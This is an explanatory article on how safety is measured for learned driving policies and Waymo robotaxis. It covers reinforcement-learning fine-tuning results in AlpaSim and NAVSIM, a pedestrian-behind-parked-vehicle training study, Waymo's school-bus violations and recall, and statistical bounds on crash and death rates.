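| AlpaSim score, all events | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A close encounter means the car came very near another road user, and the at-fault figure counts only those the car caused. Progress measures how much of the scenario the car completed. The AlpaSim score is the distance travelled divided by the number of safety events, so a higher score means the car drives further between events.

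The drop in road departures, about 110 scenarios out of 916, is far too large to be chance. The changes in close encounters are much weaker evidence. A one-point drop is about nine scenarios, and if the scenarios are independent, chance could easily produce either that drop or the three-point rise in encounters of all kinds.

The car also drove less, so it had fewer chances to leave the road or come too close to other road users. If we divide each rate by progress, road departures fell by about 44% instead of 50%, and at-fault close encounters didn't fall, going from 0.22 to 0.23 per unit of progress. This adjustment is rough, but it gives little reason to think the training made the car safer around other road users.

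The score for all events, which already accounts for distance, did not change. The car may not be to blame for many of those events, but a learned policy that brakes for no reason could still hurt someone in the car behind.

DriveWAM, another model in the same test, shows that an at-fault score can mislead. It often stood still or moved forward only briefly, and it completed 35% of the average scenario. Its at-fault score was 0.53, well above the fine-tuned Qwen model's 0.37. But it had a close encounter, at fault or not, in 56% of scenarios, and its score for all events was 0.10. SimWAM drove more aggressively and completed 62% of the average scenario, but it had at-fault close encounters in 22% of scenarios.

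Alpamayo-R1, an Nvidia model with about twice as many parameters, did better on both counts. It made 67% progress and had at-fault close encounters in 6% of scenarios, although it left the road in 17%. Its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, made 59% progress, had at-fault close encounters in 11% of scenarios and left the road in 16%. These models differ from Qwen-Drive-1.0 in size, training data and camera inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

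Another team, Da Col and colleagues, got less favourable results when they tested Qwen-Drive-1.0 on 441 AlpaSim scenes. It had at-fault collisions in 14.4% of them, against 4.8% for Alpamayo-1.5. In the same test, Qwen-Drive-1.0 took about 1.2 seconds to compute a plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 16 m.

### The benchmark and the reward

The NAVSIM benchmark uses nearly the same scoring formula as the training reward, so the gains should be clearest there. The drivable-area score rose from 96.6 to 98.2 out of 100, closing almost half of the gap to a perfect score. The collision score rose only from 98.4 to 98.6. As in AlpaSim, the training mostly fixed road departures.

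One plausible reason is that a small sideways shift can decide whether a wheel crosses the road edge, so a group of eight slightly different paths will often contain both good and bad examples. Avoiding a collision may require a much earlier or stronger change, such as braking for a car that has only just begun to pull out, and small variations on the same path might never include it. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

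Progress rose from 82.4 to 84.8 on NAVSIM but fell in AlpaSim. NAVSIM scores a single planned path, while in AlpaSim the car has to keep replanning as it drives. Zhou and colleagues warn that further gains near the top of the NAVSIM scale may increasingly come from adapting to the scoring formula.

The human-rating results show the difference between fitting the training scenes and learning something that generalizes. On the Waymo scenes used in training, the score rose by 0.50, to above the human reference of 8.13. On held-out test scenes, it rose by 0.13, from 7.78 to 7.91. A developer who published only the training result could claim to have surpassed human driving.

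### Failures that never appear in training

As with chatbots, training can penalise a path only after the planner produces it. In one pass through the 15,000 NAVSIM scenes, the planner draws 120,000 paths. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a particular dangerous path, that path will appear about 12 times. At 1 in a million, it will appear about 0.12 times on average, so nearly nine passes out of ten will not include it.

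Including all 30,479 scenes doubles these figures to about 24 and 0.24, but the additional scenes have no explicit collision score. A dangerous path in those scenes loses reward only if it is far from the human's path or matches an example that people rated poorly.

Even if only one planned path in a million were bad, bad paths would come up often across a fleet. A car that draws a new path twice a second draws a million in about 139 hours of driving, so a thousand such cars would together draw a bad one about every eight minutes. A single bad path might do no harm, though, if the car replaces it half a second later.

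Training might still reduce these failures indirectly. The planner uses the same parameters in every scene, so learning to avoid common collisions could also make rare ones less likely. But the training run doesn't measure whether this has happened, and training could also make a rare failure more likely without anyone noticing.

All of this concerns failures like Car A's, which eventually show up as more paths are drawn. A failure like Car B's can appear only if the training scenes include a person lying in the road. If one scene in a million does, the chance that 15,000 randomly chosen scenes include one is 1.5%. Repeating the same scenes doesn't raise that chance.

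Even if the scene is included, all eight paths may hit the person. The collision score is then zero for all of them, so it doesn't separate them. The distance term in Qwen-Drive-1.0's reward still gives the highest score to the path closest to the human driver's. If the human braked, this could gradually teach the planner to brake, but it would be learning from the recording, since none of the eight paths stops in time.

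Some evidence suggests that failures of this kind remain in the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues had it generate six paths for each NAVSIM test scene, then used the recorded future, which a real car would not have, to pick the path with the best score. This reduced the shortfall only from 1.4 to 1.2 points in the collision score and from 1.8 to 1.6 in the drivable-area score. In most scenes where the usual path failed, the other candidates apparently failed too.

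The candidates are also very similar to each other. On another set of recordings, the fine-tuned model's six paths averaged 0.47 m from the human's path over three seconds, and the closest was 0.43 m away. Sampling more paths therefore adds little. Developers need scenes in which the model fails and a source of better actions for those scenes.

### A teacher that practises without images

Closed-loop reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for a camera-based model, because the simulator has to render new images for every attempt. OPTED, the fine-tuning method from the first section, avoids most of this computation by training a separate teacher model. The teacher receives a detailed map and the exact positions and speeds of other road users, so it can train in a fast simulator that renders no images.

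Da Col and colleagues train the teacher with PPO. Collisions and road departures don't end an attempt, so the teacher can keep incurring penalties until it recovers, and it learns how to recover. They then freeze the teacher and let the student, a camera-based model, drive in AlpaSim. From each position the student reaches, the teacher drives for a few seconds in the fast simulator, and the student learns to reproduce that path.

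This is the same basic idea as DAgger, with a learned teacher in place of a human expert. In a controlled comparison without camera images, the method matched direct reinforcement learning while using about a thousand times fewer simulator interactions for the student. The camera-based results were more mixed:

| Model | Scene score | Kilometres per infraction | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
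| LTFv6, original | 26.5% | 0.23 | 10.2% |
| LTFv6 with OPTED | 41.8% | 0.43 | 23.4% |
| VaVAM, original | 3.9% | 0.08 | 18.6% |
| VaVAM with OPTED | 37.1% | 0.25 | 13.5% |

The scene score, which is the main score of a public AlpaSim competition, rose for both models, but LTFv6 had at-fault collisions in more than twice as many scenes as before. A developer who looked only at the scene score would miss this increase. LTFv6's distance per infraction also rose, so the car must have driven further, committed fewer infractions of other kinds, or both, but this does not make up for the harm to a person it hits.

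A competing method that keeps the student closer to recorded human driving had fewer at-fault collisions than OPTED on both models (17.1% and 11.0%), but its scene scores were also lower (32.9% and 30.7%). The best method therefore depends on how much weight we give to collisions, and the overall score is calculated with a particular weight already set.

Learning from a teacher with perfect information is also difficult because the teacher can react to things the student can't see. Suppose a child is standing behind a parked van. The teacher is given the child's position and slows down, but the student's cameras show only the van. With no child there, the teacher might not slow down, yet the student's images can be the same, so it can't learn to tell the two cases apart. It needs a rule based on what it can see, such as slowing down near any van that could hide someone.

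### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried to teach such a rule. They reconstructed 140 real street scenes in 3D, then added a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who walks out from behind it. They also made a control version of each scene with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian.

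The model learns to reproduce the path of a rule-based expert that drives through each scene. The training uses no reward. In both versions, the expert slows to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) before reaching the parked vehicle. If a pedestrian appears, the expert brakes after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and aims to stop one metre short.

Let d be the time in seconds that the car would need to reach the pedestrian at 4 m/s. The distance is 4d metres. The reaction uses up 2 m and the safety margin another 1 m, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. Stopping from speed v over distance s requires a deceleration of v²/(2s), so here the car needs

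16 / (2·(4d − 3)) = 8/(4d − 3) m/s².

The test scenes use values of d from 1.1 to 2.0 seconds, which require braking at between 5.7 and 1.6 m/s². A d of 1.0 second requires 8 m/s², the hardest braking the expert allows. If the pedestrian appears any later, the expert can't stop with its full margin either.

Arriving slowly greatly reduces the braking needed. At d = 1.35 the pedestrian is 5.4 m away, and a car at 4 m/s needs to brake at 3.3 m/s². From the same distance, a car at 6 m/s needs about 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

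After each round of training, the researchers measured how often the model failed at each level of difficulty and made more training scenes at the levels where it failed most. With equal amounts of training, the model ReCogDrive reached a collision-free rate of 0.751 with this method, compared with 0.691 when each difficulty level got the same number of scenes.

After five rounds, ReCogDrive's collision-free rate had risen from 0.390 to 0.765 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.81), but nearly a quarter of its planned paths would still have hit the pedestrian. This rate is an open-loop measure. The researchers placed the model at fixed moments along the expert's drive and checked each planned path for a collision.

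The model had mainly learned to slow down before the parked vehicle, which it did in 63% of the relevant tests, up from 30%. It responded much more weakly to a pedestrian who had just become visible. Its plan was more than a metre shorter when the pedestrian was there than when the street was empty in only 18.5% of scene pairs, up from 4.5%.

This isn't necessarily a bad way to drive, since slowing early gives the car more time. But the model largely hadn't learned to brake for people, though a reader who saw only the collision-free rate might conclude that it had.

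### Safety by hardly moving

The control scenes were essential. Without them in training, the collision-free rate rose to 0.944, compared with 0.751 for the version with controls at the same stage, but the model had learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. On empty streets its plans covered only 22% of the expert's distance, down from 67%, and its response to a visible pedestrian almost disappeared.

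LAW, a third model in the study, was an even clearer case. Before additional training, it had a collision-free rate of 0.967 and hit no pedestrians in closed-loop simulation, but it barely moved, so it never got past the pedestrian's crossing point. Training lowered its collision-free rate to 0.791 but made it capable of driving.

A specification that only forbids collisions would rank the nearly stationary model first, so these experiments also need to measure progress and unnecessary braking. Reinforcement learning involves the same trade-off, because the reward weights determine how much collision risk is acceptable for the car to move forward.

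New training can also damage what a model learned earlier. After the pedestrian training, Luo and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to stop at stop signs, while keeping pedestrian examples in the training data. Its pedestrian collision-free rate fell from 0.765 to 0.669 after two rounds, then rose to 0.733 after four. In a separate test, when they trained ReCogDrive on the new pedestrian scenes without mixing in ordinary driving, its error on ordinary driving grew by 41%. A safety result therefore applies only to the version tested, and developers have to repeat the test after each update.

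### From fixed recordings to a moving car

Models that improved in open-loop tests did not always drive more safely in closed-loop simulation, where they drove for themselves. Reinforcement learning raised the open-loop collision-free rate of AutoVLA, the study's other vision-language-action model, from 0.261 to 0.579. But it also raised the share of AutoVLA's closed-loop drives with a pedestrian collision from 36% to 75%.

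The researchers then added closed-loop training in which the rule-based expert supplied corrections. This was again a form of DAgger, not reinforcement learning. Two rounds reduced AutoVLA's collisions to 12%.

ReCogDrive's collision rate fell from 44% to 10% after the open-loop stage and to 5% after the closed-loop stage. Safe passes rose from 15% to 86% of drives over the two stages. The eight remaining collisions, in 163 drives, all occurred in a type of situation that the training had specifically targeted.

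Finally, the researchers put ReCogDrive in a full-size Ford van in an empty parking lot, with no additional training on real images. They pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to prevent a possible collision:

| Version | Safe passages | Median speed when the dummy appeared |
|---|---|---|
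| Original | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s |
| After closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s |

The version with open-loop training approached more slowly and had a median of 3.6 seconds before reaching the dummy's path, compared with 1.9 seconds for the original. The extra time matters a lot because the model takes about 0.8 seconds to compute a plan. None of the versions brought the van to a full stop.

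The version with closed-loop training did best in simulation but worse than the open-loop version on the van. Luo and colleagues suggest that this may be because the simulator executes only the first point of each planned path before the model plans again. Training could then improve that point while the rest of the path gets worse. This explanation is consistent with their other tests in simulation, where the open-loop collision-free rate, which is measured over the entire path, fell from 0.765 to 0.534 after the closed-loop stage.

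Five trials per version are too few to establish any of these differences. If the original and open-loop versions were equally safe and had five successes between them in ten trials, the open-loop version would have at least four of them about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are 1% to 72% for the original, 28% to 99% for the open-loop version and 5% to 85% for the closed-loop version, so the closed-loop version's apparent setback may also be due to chance.

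The slower approach speeds and the simulation results add to the evidence from the trial counts that the open-loop version really improved. But even five safe passages out of five would have been consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 45% in such encounters.

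## Waymo and the stopped school buses: violations reported after the fix

In November 2025, Waymo finished updating the software on about 3,000 robotaxis so that they would stop driving past school buses that were loading or unloading children. A year later, NHTSA reported that most of the violations it had identified came after the update. The update may have failed, but we can't tell from the number of violations without also knowing how often the cars met a stopped bus before and after the update.

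When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals. This rule is an unusually clear specification for driving, and a camera on the bus can record violations.

### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA gave this account when it opened its first inquiry on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

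School districts had recorded more violations. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In a letter dated 20 November, the Austin district in Texas listed 19 since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, as Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probing Reports of Waymos Illegally Passing School Buses 19 Times* (2025) reports.

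The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Waymo declined and announced a recall on 5 December, saying it considered its recent fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo owned all 3,067 affected cars and installed the update on them between 5 and 17 November, so none needed a workshop visit or further installation when it filed recall 25E084 on 10 December. Some of Austin's five November cases may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

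### The cause that Waymo gave

Waymo explained the fault in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the path.

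The existing features began to cause violations only when Waymo changed the predictions they relied on, so a developer who tested the new prediction method separately could easily have missed the problem. The update gave staying stopped for a bus with active signals priority over getting out of the way. It also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which the report doesn't describe.

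In these documents, neither Waymo nor the federal investigators attribute the fault to reinforcement learning or any other named training method. The new prediction method may have involved retraining a network, but Waymo doesn't say so. The case therefore isn't evidence that fine-tuning made the cars worse. It matters here because a developer who corrects a behaviour has to check the correction on the road, whatever caused the behaviour.

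Waymo's explanation may also cover only some of the violations. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, but Atlanta's count starts in May, and any violation before the release must have had a different cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two districts had recorded 25 incidents by 20 November. Some of those incidents may have had other causes, but the difference of 13 isn't a count of them, because citations and incidents aren't the same thing.

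Waymo gave Car and Driver magazine another explanation for the Atlanta incident of 22 September, and GearCrushers' *Waymo recalls 3000 robotaxis after failing to stop for school buses* repeats it. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and the car's sensors couldn't detect the lights or the stop sign. If that is right, changing the priorities wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the new rule applies only when the software detects active signals.

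### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The best-documented violation after the update happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, published a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

An empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

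The car behaved correctly until it received the reply. It then failed because of the information it was given, and a formal guarantee can fail in the same way. Suppose Waymo had proved that its software never moves the car while it classifies a bus's signals as active. The car could have met that guarantee throughout this incident and still passed the bus.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about its remote staff before this happened, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December. The agency asked what part remote assistance plays around stopped school buses and how the car or the remote worker decides that the car may proceed. It also defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". This is the right scope for a safety claim, because a child at the roadside faces the same danger whether the software or a remote worker made the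 mistake.

But one incident doesn't show how often remote workers caused violations. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause of this one and is also investigating others in Austin, including one that happened two days later and involved a bus on a special-needs route. The district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

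Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, which is relevant to Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Peña gave no rate for Waymo's cars or for human drivers in that statement. Even if he was right, human drivers may set a low standard, and the law requires every driver to stop.

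### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date", which was 17 November 2025. The incidents are those NHTSA identified in its earlier evaluation, now closed.

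In its query, NHTSA will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and it may then ask for a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

NHTSA marked both the total number of incidents and the number from the manufacturer as confidential in the filing, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny. The "majority" that came after the fix could therefore be 51% or 95%. The filing refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and lists eight citations from the Austin district.

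The incidents the school districts had made public by January don't show such a majority. Austin reported 23 and Atlanta six, and at least 20 of these 29 happened before 17 November. NHTSA must be counting many others, possibly later incidents, incidents elsewhere, or ones from Waymo's own records.

### What a majority can show

Let s be the share of incidents that came after the update, and let k be the number of encounters with stopped buses after the update divided by the number before it. Then

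(violation rate after) / (violation rate before) = s / ((1 − s)·k).

A result below 1 means that the cars improved. Neither s nor k is public, but the school calendar gives a rough idea of k. There were about 13 school weeks between the start of Austin's school year and 17 November 2025, and about 35 more before NHTSA opened the query. If the cars met equally many stopped buses each week, k would be 2.7. If they met twice as many per week after the update, k would be 5.4. The table shows the ratio of the two rates for several values:

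| Share of incidents after the update | k = 1 | k = 2.7 | k = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 75% | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If k is 2.7, a bare majority would mean the violation rate had fallen by 63%, and a 90% share would mean it had more than tripled.

More cars could also raise k, but that may not be what happened here. The query covers slightly fewer cars than the original recall, so if NHTSA counted incidents only for those cars, growth in the rest of the fleet can't explain the majority. k could still have risen because each car drove more miles or drove in areas with more school buses.

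Better reporting would raise the count of violations even if the driving had not changed. After September 2025, districts had reason to review their bus videos and Waymo to search its own logs. NHTSA's letter also defined the behaviour broadly, to include passing a bus that is just beginning to extend its stop arm, so a count based on that definition will include incidents unrelated to the fault Waymo described.

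NHTSA's letter asked for three years of incidents. If the agency's count goes back that far, the period before the update could be longer than the period after it. That would be worse for Waymo, because a majority of violations after the update would be much harder to explain by exposure.

According to Waymo's reply, citations stopped in March 2026. If violations stopped then too, all the incidents after the update happened between mid-November and March, a period with about as many school weeks as the faulty period in the autumn. This is roughly the column with k = 1, where a majority of incidents after the update means that the rate did not fall. On that reading, the November update achieved little, and something Waymo changed later stopped the violations.

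Austin's figures suggest that violations became less frequent after the fix. The school district recorded about 1.5 a week up to 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, there should have been about nine more in the six or so school weeks between then and 23 January, but the district's total rose by only four. If the rate hadn't changed, there would have been about a 5% chance of four or fewer. This is moderate evidence of an improvement in one city, if Waymo's cars drove about as much there as before, but the violations continued.

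### The number that would settle it

The most useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing encounter count, the number of times each vehicle "has encountered a stopped school bus". It gave Waymo until 20 January 2026 to answer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Neither NHTSA nor Waymo appears to have published the answer.

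No public figure shows how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet. The closest is the two million miles a week that NHTSA gave in October 2025. How long it would take to estimate the violation rate depends on the unknown number of encounters. If, for illustration, the cars met 3,000 buses with active signals a week, ten weeks without a violation would put the rate below about one in 10,000 encounters, at 95% confidence and assuming the encounters are independent.

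A staged test with real buses would usually be too small to show this. Even 200 encounters without a mistake would not rule out a failure rate as high as 1.5%. A staged test is better for checking a known fault, because engineers can recreate the situation in which the car moved off and see whether it now stays stopped.

The comparison on the road would also need to define violations the same way and search for them equally hard in both periods. Small numbers would still be a problem. If Waymo had ten violations before the update and five after, over the same number of encounters, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 15% of the time.

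Separating the incidents by cause would also help. If the update removed every case in which the car moved off to clear the way, but remote workers began to make more mistakes, the total might stay the same. NHTSA could then correctly conclude that Waymo had fixed the fault described in the recall report and that its cars still passed school buses too often. The agency asked for the software version and the timing of any remote assistance request in each incident, so it may have the data to tell these cases apart.

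### Restricting where the cars drive

Waymo handled another 2026 fault differently. Its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. The software had either prioritised avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. The school bus cases may have a similar mix of causes, with some cars moving off because the software had the wrong priority and others because it failed to detect that the signals were active.

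This time, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes. It began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to a later version of its recall report to NHTSA. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles that spring after one of its cars failed to stop fully for a flooded section of a high-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

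A restriction changes the operational design domain but not the policy. It is much easier to verify than a software fix, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone, however its software would have behaved there. The Austin district's proposal to suspend service during certain hours would have worked similarly for school buses, but it would have removed about eight hours of service a day. Waymo refused, so much of the evidence about its update has come from further encounters with buses carrying children.

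## Waymo's crash record: how tightly miles driven can bound a risk

Waymo publishes both its crash count and its miles driven, so anyone can calculate a crash rate and its uncertainty. No one outside the company can do the same for violations involving stopped school buses, because the public knows roughly how many there were but not how many stopped buses the cars met. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. That is enough to show with high confidence that they are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but not enough to conclude much about deaths.

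### Crashes over 271 million miles

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were someone else's fault. An "injury crash" is any crash that hurt someone, inside or outside the Waymo, and a "serious" one is a crash in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

The intervals in the table follow from Waymo's counts, assuming that crashes occur independently and that the human figures are exact:

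| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injury crashes | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
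| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. An independent study, described below, found that Waymos rarely run into other vehicles, so the Waymo was probably the car in front in most of these collisions. A car that brakes unnecessarily can cause another to hit it from behind, so Waymo is right to count these crashes.

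### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers estimate human drivers' crash rate from state records of police-reported crashes in the counties where the service runs. They count the passenger vehicles in those crashes and divide by the miles such vehicles drove, leaving out freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because a two-car collision is one crash involving two drivers, while a robotaxi company counts a crash each time one of its own cars is involved. US police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

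The researchers then raise the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. They don't adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour of day.

Both adjustments favour Waymo if they are too large, but its advantage doesn't depend on either of them. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The San Francisco benchmark matters more. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the Bay Area accounts for 54% of the expected human injury crashes with 30% of Waymo's miles. If the San Francisco benchmark were twice the true rate, the overall reduction would be 76%, and with both changes together it would be 64%. Waymo's advantage would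 disappear only if the overall benchmark were 5.6 times the true rate.

### Who has checked the numbers

The method comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed version and covers 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, as in the newer data. The 271-million-mile figures have not gone through peer review, but Waymo publishes the underlying crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

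The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body of US car insurers, did a separate analysis. Because operators must report far smaller incidents than human drivers do, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal crash reports and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the reported crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

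Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 76% under the same assumptions as before. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

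IIHS and Waymo disagree most about San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different things, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are reportable to the police may explain the lower one. But San Francisco is also the city where Waymo's overall result depends most on the benchmark.

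This is an outside check on the crash counts and the benchmark but not on the distance driven, because IIHS took the mileage from Waymo. Waymo's page also lists the institute among its research partners. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types across all operators. If Waymo's cars avoid intersection and single-vehicle crashes better than other kinds, those two types should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. The study's results point this way, although a comparison of shares can't show how often the cars crash.

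### If nothing happens in n miles

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and let λ be its true death rate per mile. The probability of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, a record without deaths would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

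A fleet that drives 100 million miles without a death has therefore shown only that its rate is below about 3 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate for all US traffic in 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), so the fleet could still be up to about 2.7 times as deadly as ordinary traffic.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made the argument well known. It used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that showing self-driving cars matched it would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and having an 80% chance of showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take more than 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded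 that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving before release.

At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo has now driven about 200 times as far, including 50.7 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July. The longer distances remain out of reach, since driving 8.8 billion miles at the same pace would take about 43 years.

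The bound assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody builds a car knowing so little about it. Its author and colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

For example, suppose the true rate is either 0.1 or 3 deaths per 100 million miles. If engineers initially think the two are equally likely, 100 million miles without a death raise their confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 95%. If they start with only 10% confidence in the lower rate, the same miles raise it to 67%. This way of reasoning is more realistic, but the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from a source other than driving data.

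### Why the evidence on deaths is weak

In September 2025, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car, whose driver fled. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports this as the only death in the federal records between June 2025 and May 2026. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the crash has to count because Waymo's comparison ignores fault for both its own cars and human drivers.

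Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. However, any fatal crashes should be among its three serious ones, unless a police report is missing, in which case Waymo marks the severity as unknown. There were therefore probably between one and three. The upper limit for each possible count is:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
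|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would have driven only just enough miles to bound its death rate at the national rate for 2025. The national rate also changes. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, and a fleet would need about 303 million miles without a death to bound its rate at that level.

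The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles. It divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, whereas a crash between a Waymo and another car counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. A proper comparison would use fatal crashes per vehicle on city streets. Waymo has published benchmarks of this kind but hasn't yet applied them.

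The injury rate can be bounded more tightly than the death rate because there are far more injury crashes than deaths. The relative uncertainty of a rate based on x events is roughly ±1.96/√x. With 183 injury crashes, that is about 14%, which hardly matters when the reduction is 82%. With one or two deaths, the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

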